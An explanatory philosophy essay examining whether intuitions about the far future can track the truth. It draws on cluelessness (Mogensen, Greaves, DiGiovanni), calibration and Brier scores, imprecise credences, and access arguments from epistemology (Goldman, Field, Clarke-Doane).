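# Can intuitions about the far future track the truth without access to its mechanisms?

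## What it means for an intuition to track the truth

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future, over thousands or millions of years, matter greatly in deciding what to do. People who act on this view cannot observe those effects and have no established model that predicts them, so at some point they rely on intuitions, which are judgements that seem right to them but that they cannot derive from stated evidence or an explicit model. Epistemologists ask whether such judgements deserve any weight. In January 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that people lack access to the relevant features of the far future, meaning that those features have no way to shape their judgements, and that it may be indeterminate whether their intuitions about the far future track the truth.

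*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) compares donating to two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes insecticidal bed nets, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. GiveWell, which rates charities by cost-effectiveness, estimated in 2018 that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. Saving a life does more good than granting a wish, so the choice looks easy.

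The question looks harder to an impartial altruist, who wants to do the most good and counts every consequence, wherever and whenever it falls. Children who survive malaria grow up and have children of their own, so bed nets may change the size of later populations, but researchers disagree about whether they make those populations larger or smaller. Lower child mortality leaves more people alive, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. Mogensen cites many studies in which the fall in births offsets the deaths averted, and others in which births fall by less than one for each death averted. The Gates Foundation holds that averting child deaths now will make the population smaller. The studies range from cross-country comparisons to quasi-experiments and have different weaknesses, so it is difficult to draw a firm conclusion from them together.

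Even if that question were settled, it would still be unclear whether a larger population is a good thing. More people put more strain on ecosystems, but they also produce more inventions, and some philosophers hold that an additional life worth living is good in itself. Population, the environment and the pace of invention could each raise or lower the risk of human extinction by a tiny amount. Mogensen quotes a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that cutting this risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million human lives, assuming that value adds up across lives. Compared with stakes that large, the lives that the nets save directly make up very little of the difference between the charities.

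So whether giving to the malaria charity is better or worse overall than giving to Make-A-Wish depends on long-run effects that nobody can estimate well. Mogensen concludes that, given some plausible assumptions about belief and decision, an impartial altruist need not prefer either charity. He is inclined to think the usual ranking is correct, but says he does not know how to defend it.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

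Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences. Only one of its two forms is a problem for the charity case.

Every action has effects that nobody can foresee. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes the journeys of strangers by a few seconds. Some of those strangers will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child later does is then partly a result of that stop. Going by the mathematics of random walks, these effects probably don't all cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root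 of the number of effects. So nobody can know whether the world will go better because someone helped the old lady.

Greaves calls this kind of ignorance simple cluelessness and argues that it is harmless. For every story in which stopping to help leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking on leads to one. A reasonable person gives both stories the same probability, so they make no difference to which action has the higher expected value, the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible outcomes. That leaves only the old lady's safe crossing to consider.

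Greaves's reasoning needs some version of the principle of indifference, which tells people to assign equal probabilities to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into "red or not red" gives red a probability of one half, while dividing them into "red, blue, yellow and so on" gives it a much smaller one. Greaves concedes that no one yet knows how to state the right restriction for most cases of interest. She still thinks a restricted version must hold, because without one we could not trust medical statistics or reason about an unfamiliar coin.

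In complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, and some reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Bed nets are an example. The arguments that the world has too many people draw on different facts and have different gaps from the arguments that it has too few. Without matching pairs of stories, the principle of indifference gives no ground for equal probabilities.

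Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) that the distinction between the two forms fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. Greaves, on the other hand, notes that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to have children also involves good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make such choices without feeling clueless. She suggests that donors may worry too much, or that her conditions may miss what actually troubles them.

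### Reliability, calibration and sensitivity

Suppose a donor has read all of this and still feels that the malaria charity is better for the world in the long run, but cannot say how much weight she gave to fertility or to invention. Tracking the truth can mean several things, and her intuition may do so in one sense but not in another.

Whether an intuition tracks the truth may be a question about reliability. Suppose a donor sees many pairs of actions, each in random order, and picks the action in each pair that she thinks has better total consequences. Her reliability is the probability that she picks correctly. Choosing at random would give a reliability of 0.5, as would always choosing the option on the left. An intuition with a reliability above 0.5 is positively correlated with the truth, which is what "truth-tracking" will mean from here on. This standard is low, since a donor with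 a reliability of 0.6 meets it but makes only about 10 more right choices per 100 than a coin flip would.

A person is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches the share of her judgements that prove right. If she is 70% confident in each of a hundred judgements, for example, about seventy should be correct. But she can be well calibrated without knowing anything useful, as when she guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and says she is 50% confident each time.

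Sensitivity concerns what a person would have believed had the facts differed. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. On his analysis of knowledge, summarised in Oxford Bibliographies' *Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (2020), a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, she would not believe it if it were false, and she would believe it if it were true. Nozick used the word "track" for beliefs that meet both of the "would" conditions, as *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* records. Philosophers now usually reserve "sensitivity" for the condition that she would not believe it if it were false.

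Tracking, in Nozick's sense, requires more than reliability. If a donor always prefers health projects to any other kind, and they are the better option in 70% of the pairs she meets, she is right 70% of the time. If she claims 70% confidence, she is also well calibrated. But she would choose a health project even when it does harm, because her rule does not respond to the facts of individual cases. The rule's overall success also needs explaining, since she may have learned it from evidence or just been lucky.

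Reliability and calibration can also differ, and the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, shows by how much. It comes from Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on scoring weather forecasts. The score is the average of (p − x)² over all the forecasts, where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who says "50%" every time scores 0.25 whatever happens, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Brier's original scale ran from 0 to 2.)

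Suppose a forecaster always says there is a 90% chance that the option she picks is the better one, and she is right 60% of the time. When she is right, her error is 0.1, which squares to 0.01. When she is wrong, it is 0.9, which squares to 0.81. Her average squared error is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who always says "50%". Her picks still point towards the truth, because a donor who followed them would choose the better option more often than one who tossed a coin.

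This is because the forecaster's score equals (p − r)² + r(1 − r), where r is her reliability and p is the confidence she always states. In the example this is 0.09 + 0.24. The 0.09 comes from overconfidence, and she could avoid it by saying "60%". She would then score 0.24, only just better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying "50%". At a reliability of 0.6, any stated confidence between 50% and 70% beats always saying "50%", and anything above 70% does worse. At a reliability of 0.55, the upper limit falls to 60%.

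To turn a weak intuition into a probability, a person has to know roughly how weak it is. If she only wants to choose between two options, and every choice has the same stakes, she needs to know only that the intuition's reliability is above 0.5. Weather forecasters can measure their reliability by comparing their forecasts with the weather, but nobody can do this for the far future. Mogensen points out that attempts to alter the long-run course of civilisation play out over periods too long for anyone to observe. Any figure for the reliability of far-future intuitions therefore needs an indirect argument, which may not yield a single figure.

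### Imprecise credences

The usual theory represents a credence, or degree of belief, as a single number between 0 and 1, which can be more exact than the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks how confident a person should be that the global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, and why the answer should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton infers that they already accept some imprecision and that the only question left is how much.

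One of Clifton's readers objected that 0.5 is a single number too. The reader argued that the long decimal is misleading because it suggests that the speaker's estimate would barely move with new evidence, and that a person can avoid that impression while still giving one number. Elga (2010) makes a more general objection in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, arguing that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities.

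Defenders of imprecision represent a person's opinion as an imprecise credence, a set of probability functions that often gives an interval for a particular claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members have exact but differing opinions. The person prefers an option when all the members agree that it has the higher expected value, but she may have no ranking when they disagree.

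Suppose the effects of bed nets on population will favour the malaria charity over the other charity by 100 units of value or count against it by 100 units, and let q be the donor's credence that they will favour it. If we leave out for now the lives that the nets save directly, the expected advantage of the malaria charity is 100q − 100(1 − q), or 200q − 100.

If q is exactly 0.5, the expected advantage is zero and the donor is indifferent. Adding back the directly saved lives, counted as 2 units, raises the advantage to 2, so the malaria charity is the better choice. Any improvement to one side would break the tie in the same way.

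Suppose instead that q is imprecise and runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected advantage then runs from −20 to +20. Including the saved lives shifts the range to −18 to +22, but some members of the committee still favour Make-A-Wish. The donor therefore cannot rank the malaria charity as better, worse or equally good. The two options remain incomparable for her despite the small improvement to one of them.

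Philosophers call this last feature insensitivity to mild sweetening. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes it with two items, A and B, and slightly better versions of each, A+ and B+. A person may prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, yet have no preference between A and B, between A+ and B, or between A and B+. How much sweetening counts as mild depends on the spread of opinion. In the charity example, an improvement of more than 20 units would decide the choice. Better evidence would also decide it, because imprecision prevents a ranking only when the range of possible advantages crosses zero. If q ran from 0.55 to 0.65, the advantage from population effects alone would lie between +10 and +30, and the donor could prefer the malaria charity without an exact credence.

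A credence is indeterminate when the evidence and the rules of good reasoning do not settle it, so that "more likely", "less likely" and "equally likely" are all unjustified. People easily confuse this with a credence of 50%, which is a definite opinion that the two possibilities are equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Mark Kaplan on the parallel difference between indifference, where a person has determined that two options are equally preferable, and indecision, where they have not.

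Indeterminacy is just as easy to confuse with a probability that someone has yet to work out. Few people can say offhand how likely a fair coin is to land heads at least seven times in ten tosses, but anyone with time and paper can find the answer (176/1,024, or about 17%). The statistician Peter Walley insisted on separating a correct but unknown probability from real indeterminacy. When a probability is indeterminate, further thought about the same evidence would not uncover a hidden number, although new evidence might narrow the range.

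Mogensen uses the maximality rule to determine what a donor may do when her credences leave the charities incomparable. The rule permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value according to every probability function in the set. In a choice between these two charities alone, it permits either. He claims only that the rule is too plausible to dismiss. He also admits that he cannot prove that a rational person's credences must spread widely enough to include a function that favours Make-A-Wish, and says that his argument rests "in large part on an appeal to intuition". The case for indeterminacy therefore depends on a judgement about how far the evidence leaves opinion open.

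The reliability of an intuition can be indeterminate as well. Suppose that, given everything the donor knows about how her intuition in favour of the malaria charity arose, she can only justify placing its reliability between 0.45 and 0.6. At 0.6 the intuition is a weak guide to the better charity, and at 0.45 it favours the worse one slightly more often than not. She therefore can't justify saying that the intuition is better than a coin toss, or that it is exactly as good as one.

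## The argument from lack of access

A donor whose credence covers a range can still pick the number in it that seems most plausible and use that. If good reasoning required this, imprecision would make little difference in practice, because every range would shrink to a best guess and every pair of options would get a ranking. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that good reasoning does not require this. The essay has only a few lines about access to the far future, which answer one particular defence of the best guess.

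### The best guess at gunpoint

Suppose again that the donor's credence that population effects favour the malaria charity ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, with 100 units of value at stake either way. She finds 0.6 more plausible than 0.4, so she gives the two figures weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Philosophers call these higher-order weights, because they are weights on probabilities. The weighted average is 0.54, which gives the malaria charity an expected advantage of 100 × 0.54 − 100 × 0.46 = 8 units and lets her rank the two charities, which she could not do with the range alone.

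DiGiovanni gives the example of a campaign to pause AI development. Someone unsure whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe might feel that, with more thought, they would be more likely to settle on a 45% chance that it lowers the risk than on a 65% chance. He considers the objection that someone who keeps the whole interval of probabilities discards this information.

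He replies that the weights often have the same problem as the credence. Different intuitions support different weights, and the person may not know how to balance them. If the donor can only say that the weight on 0.6 should be between 0.3 and 0.7, her average runs from 0.46 to 0.54 and the expected advantage from −8 to +8, so she still can't tell whether the advantage is positive or negative.

He then grants, for the sake of argument, that the number a person would give if forced to name one is better than any other single number, but it doesn't follow that giving that number is better than giving no single number. A donor can treat her intuition as evidence that shifts her range without reducing it to one number. She also doesn't have to average in order to choose a charity. If the expected consequences leave both charities permissible, she can choose between them on other moral grounds.

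The argument from lack of access is part of DiGiovanni's reply to the objection that the gunpoint answer is, in his words, "always at least slightly truth-tracking", and that this is a strong reason to average in the way it suggests.

### The argument step by step

DiGiovanni lists three areas where intuitions may point away from the truth. For political forecasting and stock market predictions he cites studies of how people performed. For the far future he cites none, and suggests instead that our intuitions could be biased because we lack access to its features. His reasoning has five steps:

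1. People lack access to the features of the far future that determine which of two actions is better.
2. This makes it less plausible that their intuitions track far-future mechanisms, the causal processes that would carry an action's effects into the distant future and settle their size and direction.
3. So there are reasons to think that these intuitions could deviate systematically from the truth, as well as reasons to think that they track it.
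4. Nobody knows how to weigh the two sets of reasons against each other.
5. So it is indeterminate whether the intuitions track the truth overall.

He adds that he is not claiming our intuitions are worse than chance overall. He is answering a claim that contains the word "always", so a single area where tracking is in real doubt is enough to refute it. But step 5 is stronger than the refutation requires. It implies that nobody can justify placing the reliability of far-future intuitions above, below or exactly at 0.5.

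The essay does not define access. If it meant observation, step 1 would be true, but the argument would also count against forecasts of next week's weather, which nobody has observed either. DiGiovanni addressed this point in a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026, *AMA*). Ben West asked whether people are clueless because they have not yet developed a good enough theory, because nobody can ever test such a theory by observing far-future value, or because the most important considerations lie beyond any theory. DiGiovanni mostly favoured the first explanation but was open to the others. People could in principle stop being clueless without ever observing the outcome, given enough information about the cosmos and enough modelling and induction.

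DiGiovanni thinks the bar is very high, however. Good calibration over a few years may not carry over to the far future, and a theory without such evidence behind it would have to capture an enormously complex set of factors. Access therefore has to include any route by which facts about the far future could shape a person's judgements. Step 1 is then a claim about how poor the existing routes are, and it can be true to a greater or lesser degree. DiGiovanni guesses that people are getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes.

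### When people can trust their intuitions

Nobody foresees every consequence of an everyday action either, so anyone who makes this argument needs to explain why it doesn't also undermine ordinary decisions. DiGiovanni addresses this in a sequence of posts, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only coarsely. He argues that people can trust their intuitions despite unawareness when they deeply understand the mechanisms that determine an action's consequences and have consistently succeeded in similar cases.

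His example is eating a sandwich. People haven't considered every way a sandwich could turn out to be deadly, but they don't need to suspend judgement about whether it is safe to eat. They understand the physical systems involved well enough to predict that it almost certainly won't kill them. It would be arbitrary to suppose that some hidden mechanism makes it lethal, and Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, justifies giving such a mechanism a very low probability. People also get constant feedback on systems of this kind, and they learn more from it about the mechanisms than they could put into words.

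Condition B helps with everyday problems whose mechanisms people don't understand. Humans have solved countless problems on this scale, and the surprises have mostly been small variations that seldom completely reversed what people believed. So a person can expect the next such problem to be much like the others unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise.

DiGiovanni does not make it entirely clear whether trust requires both conditions. He joins them with "and" when he summarises the point, but he discusses condition B for cases where condition A fails, which suggests that a good record can be enough. The difference would matter for a medicine that works in trial after trial although nobody knows how. It does not affect his conclusion about the far future, where he thinks people meet neither condition.

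In his view, Condition A fails because the largest effects of present actions depend on things without precedent. His examples include the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), civilisation after it has spread into space, and dealings with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. People have little or no feedback on any of these. The lack of precedent matters more than distance in time. If AI sped up technological change enough, he argues, the next five to ten years could be as hard for us to foresee as the whole twentieth century was for someone in 1900.

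Condition B fails because nobody has a track record of improving the far future. People who try to do the most good have instead repeatedly found considerations that reversed whether their actions seemed good or bad overall.

DiGiovanni thinks that intuitions about everyday goals and intuitions about total consequences differ in how precise they are. He does not think that complexity alone makes people clueless, or that intuitions suddenly stop working at some scale. A person can know that the Eiffel Tower is taller than the Louvre without knowing either height exactly, because the plausible ranges don't overlap. Similarly, the range of expected values is narrow enough to compare options for everyday goals, but he thinks it is too wide to compare their total consequences.

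An intuition may therefore have some value and still not settle a choice. Like the directly saved lives in the charity example, it can act as a mild sweetening that leaves the two options incomparable. This gives DiGiovanni a second argument for his conclusion, which requires only that the intuition carry too little weight to shift the range far enough, not that its reliability be indeterminate.

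### The 2026 restatement

DiGiovanni published a shorter version in June 2026 to invite criticism, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. It has three premises:

- **Normative:** to prefer one action to another for the sake of its total consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
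- **Conceptual:** if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no reason to expect that her idealised self would rank either action higher, or would rank them equally.
- **Empirical:** because of unawareness, people's understanding of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

So nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on these grounds, although values such as honesty and compassion can still guide a choice.

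DiGiovanni treats the claim that intuitions are slightly better than chance as an objection to the conceptual premise. He has not seen anyone make "better than chance" precise, so he takes it to mean that our intuitions are positively correlated with what we would prefer if we could add up all the consequences. Intuitions could correlate strongly with these ideal preferences and still only weakly with outcomes, because an ideal reasoner with our evidence can be wrong about what will happen. Suppose a donor agrees with the ideal reasoner in 80% of choices between two actions, and the ideal reasoner picks the better action in 60% of them. If her disagreements are unrelated to the ideal reasoner's mistakes, she picks the better action in 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of choices.

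In reply, DiGiovanni points out that there is no direct evidence that intuitions about total consequences tend to be right. There is weak positive evidence, for instance from research on near-term forecasting. He sets this against biases in which hypotheses occur to people and against the results of explicit models, and thinks it is ambiguous how to weigh the two sides. A donor might answer that her intuition about the weighing is also better than chance, but he replies that the same question arises about that intuition.

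DiGiovanni describes the biases in an earlier post, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025). People inclined to act may think more readily of reasons why acting would help, and risk-averse people of reasons why it would do harm. What people read, whom they talk to and what interests them also affect which considerations they come across. The considerations a person knows about are therefore not a random sample of those that matter, and nobody knows which way the sample is biased overall.

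New discoveries do not easily correct this. Suppose a donor finds a serious objection to a project she has long supported. She might reasonably suspect that there are others she has not found. To work out how far to lower her opinion of the project, she would need to estimate how likely she was to find this objection if there were many others, and if there were few. She has almost no basis for either estimate.

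In an explicit model, a person divides a broad possibility into more specific scenarios, gives each a value, and calculates the expected value under every set of probabilities that her evidence leaves open. One of DiGiovanni's illustrations has two scenarios, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 under one set and 0.2 and 0.8 under another. If the scenarios are worth +10 and −10 units, the expected value is +6 under the first set and −6 under the second. These have opposite signs, so the model gives no ranking.

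He applies the method to research on AI control, which looks good on some reasonable estimates and bad on others. He acknowledges that he made the numbers up and says this is his point, because he sees no grounds for narrower ranges.

Biases and explicit models play different roles in the argument, although the 2026 summary puts them on the same side. If people are biased in which hypotheses they think of, their intuition may depend on a skewed sample, which is a reason to doubt it. An explicit model is separate evidence about the actions, and it could leave the choice open even if a donor's intuition were known to be somewhat reliable. Only the biases bear directly on whether the intuition's reliability is indeterminate.

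### Less reliable, unreliable and indeterminately reliable

Readers can easily take the argument to support any of three conclusions, which have different consequences for a donor. Suppose her intuition favours the malaria charity, 100 units of long-run value are at stake either way, and she has no other evidence about the long run. As before, the lives the nets save directly are worth 2 units.

| Conclusion | Reliability of the intuition | Expected long-run advantage of the malaria charity | With directly saved lives | Result |
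|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable | 0.6, compared with 0.7 for everyday matters | +20 | +22 | Malaria charity is better |
| Unreliable | 0.5 | 0 | +2 | Malaria charity is better |
| Indeterminately reliable | 0.45 to 0.6 | −10 to +20 | −8 to +22 | No ranking |

If the intuition is merely less reliable than her everyday judgements, she should trust it less, but it still favours the same charity. Most people would accept that intuitions about the far future are less reliable, and step 2 supports this.

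An intuition that performs at chance gives her no information. She can ignore it and decide based on the lives saved directly, which makes her choice easier than before. If she somehow knew that her intuition was right only, say, 40% of the time, she could choose the opposite of what seems right and be correct 60% of the time.

Only indeterminate reliability prevents the donor from ranking the options, and DiGiovanni concludes that reliability is indeterminate. For the same reason, he rejects Magnus Vinding's more modest suggestion, made in a comment, that some heuristics might be slightly better than others in expectation, or that people can do at least marginally better than nothing. DiGiovanni answered that "slightly better in expectation" does not make sense here. To say that one option is slightly better is to claim that its expected advantage is small and positive. The donor cannot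 claim this in the last row of the table, because the advantage there has no determinate sign.

### From lack of access to systematic error

Lack of access does not by itself lead to the last row of the table. Suppose a donor with no access compares acting with not acting in many cases. Her picks are unrelated to which option is better. If she picks acting in a share *a* of the cases, and acting is better in a share *b*, her reliability is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). When *b* is 0.5, it is exactly 0.5 whatever *a* is, so her intuition is worthless, but its reliability is not indeterminate.

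Her reliability differs from 0.5 only if she picks one option more often than the other and one of them is better more often. Suppose she picks acting 90% of the time. If acting is better in 60% of cases, her reliability is 0.58, and if it is better in 40% of cases, her reliability is 0.42. She does not know which is true, but if the two possibilities are equally likely, they average out at 0.5, much as the stories about future dictators cancel out in simple cluelessness. Her reliability is indeterminate only if there are different reasons on each side that she cannot weigh against each other, as in complex cluelessness.

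There is therefore a gap between steps 2 and 3, because lack of access removes a reason to expect intuitions to track the truth but gives no reason to expect them to err systematically. In the 2025 essay, DiGiovanni writes as if lack of access could itself cause bias. His later account of how hypotheses come to mind is a better candidate for explaining bias, because it describes ways in which people's judgements might be skewed.

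Robert Jones, posting on behalf of the AI model Claude, raised the same issue in the question session. Jones described an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. A coin drawn from the urn could have almost any bias, but the right credence that it will land on a given side is exactly one half, because the possibilities are symmetrical. Jones asked why considerations nobody has thought of should be any different.

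DiGiovanni agreed about the coin but replied that a person can have a general reason to think unknown considerations favor one side without being able to name any of them, and he cited the biases in how people discover hypotheses. After a competition for critiques that drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*), he claimed to have positive grounds for thinking that people are unaware of weighty considerations on both sides, or know them only in outline. He stressed that he was not arguing from the mere possibility of unknown objections.

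Jones accepted that a general reason could be enough, but asked whether there could be a limit to how much these biases matter. Suppose the evidence from forecasting justifies a reliability of 0.55 before any allowance for bias. If bias could shift that figure by at most 0.03 in either direction, the range would be 0.52 to 0.58, and the donor could still say that her intuition is better than a coin toss. If bias could shift it by 0.1, the range would be 0.45 to 0.65, and she could no longer say so because the range includes values below 0.5.

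## Whether knowledge of a thing requires contact with it

DiGiovanni's argument begins with the claim that people lack access to the far future. Access cannot mean causal contact, because people know that the sun will rise tomorrow without having had contact with any future event. Philosophers have debated similar problems since the 1960s, mostly about mathematics and morality, and their arguments help show what access to the far future would have to be.

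### How people can know about the future

In *A causal theory of knowing* (1967), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a person knows an empirical fact only if the right kind of causal process connects the fact with her belief. In the simplest case the fact causes the belief, as when someone sees that it is raining. Direct causation can't explain knowledge of the future, because later events don't cause earlier beliefs. Goldman therefore allowed a second pattern, in which the fact and the belief have a common cause. In one of his examples, a man intends to go downtown on Monday and tells a friend so on Sunday. His intention causes the friend's belief and later causes the trip. Knowledge of tomorrow's sunrise works the same way. The Earth's rotation caused the sunrises that people have seen, which led them to expect another, and will cause the next one.

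Common causes are easy to find, however. The Big Bang is presumably a cause of almost every fact and almost every belief, so nearly any true belief would count as knowledge. Goldman avoids this result by requiring the person to reconstruct the important links in the causal chain. The friend can do this because he reasons from the man's words to his intention, and from his intention to the trip. Hardly anyone can reconstruct even a tiny part of the chain from the Big Bang to a particular belief.

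The donor choosing between the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish has a similar difficulty. Present birth rates influence both her intuition, through the studies she has read, and the size of the population a thousand years from now, so her intuition and the far future have a common cause. But she cannot trace how present birth rates affect the total value of everything that follows, and without knowing this, the common cause may not help her. Similarly, someone who watches a coin spinning in the air sees the motion that will determine how it lands, but still calls it correctly only half the time.

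Some indirect ways of predicting the distant future are very reliable. Engineers who bury plutonium-239 today know from the law of radioactive decay that half of it will be left in about 24,000 years. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a stable cycle of about 18 years, although they did not know what caused eclipses. Other forecasts rely on similar processes that have already taken place. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, partly because they have observed older stars that have already done so.

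The Babylonians could not reconstruct the links between one eclipse and the next, so on Goldman's account they may not have known that an eclipse was coming. Their predictions were still right far more often than chance. A person can therefore track the truth without Goldman's kind of knowledge, and without understanding the mechanism, if the regularity holds.

The older stars are a problem for Goldman's theory. Their connection to the Sun's future is mainly a general truth about how stars burn, which is not an event that can cause a belief. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, notes that the causal theory does not seem to work for general truths or for events far away in space or time. Almost all philosophers have rejected the theory, and Goldman himself did so long ago. A longtermist therefore doesn't need to trace a causal chain of Goldman's kind, but she does need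 something that could make her judgements vary with the facts.

For the bed nets, a law or regularity would have to connect a change in today's population with the value of the distant future. The best candidates establish only part of that connection. For example, as most countries have grown richer, their birth rates have fallen, but this pattern is only a couple of centuries old. It also gives the donor no evidence about whether a smaller population would be better.

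### Why agreement needs an explanation

Most philosophers think numbers have no location and no effects, so a causal theory of knowledge makes it hard to see how anyone knows that 2 + 3 = 5. Paul Benacerraf raised this problem in 1973. His version depended on the causal theory, which Goldman had restricted to empirical facts, so it is no longer very persuasive. As Clarke-Doane explains, most philosophers discuss Hartry Field's version, which doesn't rely on the causal theory.

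Field grants that mathematicians' beliefs are true and have some justification, then asks why they agree with the facts. He argues that if this agreement appears impossible in principle to explain, that undermines the beliefs, whatever other reasons support them. He compares the case to someone who claims to have accurate beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal, although no news could have reached him. Berry, in *Coincidence Avoidance and Formulating the Access Problem*, argues that this informal version of the problem is the best one, because it relies on little more than a general rule against accepting unexplained coincidences.

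Field's demand is fairly mild. As Clarke-Doane points out, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone could explain how sight works, so a belief can be justified before anyone can explain why it is reliable. Its justification is undermined only if no such explanation seems possible.

By that standard, intuitions about the far future are better off than beliefs about numbers. Baras, in *Our Reliability Is In Principle Explainable*, presents the problem as one about truths that have no causal role. Far-future mechanisms are causal and will develop from conditions that people can study now, so nothing rules out, in principle, an explanation of how someone came to have accurate intuitions about them. DiGiovanni agrees that people could in principle stop being clueless, so he cannot simply adopt Field's argument.

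Field grants that mathematicians are reliable and asks how this could be. That assumption is well supported, since engineers use mathematics to build bridges that stay up. But nobody has observed whether intuitions about the far future turn out to be right, so a donor who relies on one has no known success to explain. To have any reason to think her intuition is reliable, she would need to show how it could have become so.

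The philosopher Mark Balaguer answers Field's problem by holding that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects, so mathematicians cannot go wrong as long as they avoid contradictions. This would explain their success without any contact with those objects. The same answer does not work for intuitions about the far future, because people can tell countless consistent stories about the year 5000 and nearly all of them are false.

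Clarke-Doane's own answer relies on safety. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on the matter, given how she formed it. A true belief can fail to be safe in two ways. The facts could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or the belief could easily have been different while the facts stayed the same. Mathematical facts could not have been different, and evolution may have made the most basic mathematical beliefs inevitable. If so, these beliefs are safe even though numbers have no effect on anyone.

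The donor's intuition could fail in both ways. Parents could have responded differently to lower child mortality without her hearing of it, and she might have formed the opposite intuition if she had read different books. Clarke-Doane describes two familiar ways people learn to distrust a set of beliefs. Someone who finds out that a pill gave her random beliefs about a subject learns that she could easily have believed something else. If she finds out that she tends to overrate herself, she learns that she would have thought well of her work even if it were bad. A donor may suspect that her confidence in a favourite cause has either of these faults, and she cannot reply that the truth about the cause could not have been different.

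She also has to decide whether an additional life worth living is good in itself, which is not a question about mechanisms. Many philosophers regard basic moral truths as necessary, so Field's original problem applies much more directly to this question. Her intuition about the malaria charity therefore combines a contingent forecast with a moral view, and she needs a separate reason to trust each.

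### What evolution did not select for

*An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues from evolution that no such reason exists. It starts from the premise that beliefs about which actions improve the long-term future depend decisively on judgement calls, meaning intuitions that the available evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines.

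From a fully longtermist point of view, even the seemingly obvious good of reducing the risk of human extinction depends on such things as how humans will treat animals, whether digital minds can suffer, whether humanity will spread wild animals to other planets, and whether another civilisation would replace ours and do better. People have to weigh these considerations against each other and allow for any they have not thought of. The author claims only that equally capable people with the same evidence could reach different verdicts, not that every verdict is wrong.

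The other premise is that evolution has never selected, even indirectly, against individuals who could not correctly judge the far-future effects of actions. The conclusion is that nobody is warranted in holding a view about which actions longtermism recommends.

The author considers the objection that people who know how to influence the distant future have an evolutionary advantage because their influence lasts. This may favour people who have a large effect, whether or not that effect is good. Another objection is that sound judgement about the far future could be a by-product of traits that helped our ancestors survive. The author replies that this would be a lucky coincidence, which is much the same complaint Field makes about mathematics.

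People might still wonder why anyone has these intuitions if they do not reflect the truth. The author compares them to the popular picture of aliens as small green creatures. We can doubt that evolution gave humans accurate ideas about aliens without knowing where the picture came from. These intuitions may come from applying old habits of thought in a new environment, from an accident of evolution, or from a tendency towards optimism about humanity's future, which could have helped people survive and have children whether or not it was accurate.

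Besides leaving people without access, optimism of this kind would bias their judgements towards actions that help humanity survive, even where survival made the future worse. DiGiovanni's argument depends on a source of systematic error like this, but the post offers optimism only as one possible explanation and gives no evidence that it is the right one.

In the comments, Michael St. Jules pointed out that the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. It also requires that only evolutionary pressure could have made people good at these judgement calls, and that a belief is warranted only if such pressure helped shape it. Phenomenal conservatism instead holds that a person has some justification for believing something simply because it seems true to her. The author conceded that he had assumed warranted beliefs must track the truth better than chance.

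Phenomenal conservatism might entitle the donor to hold her view, but it gives no reason to think that people who feel as she does are right more than half the time. Even if she is justified in this weaker sense, her intuition may not track the truth.

Another commenter raised the 2024 US presidential election, arguing that well-informed people disagreed about who would win and relied partly on hunches they could not explain, but did not all have to put the odds at 50%. The author agreed that election forecasts depend on judgement calls. He said the evolutionary argument does not apply to them, however, because some forecasters have good records, and he suggested that people who could sense where opinion in their social group was heading had survived better.

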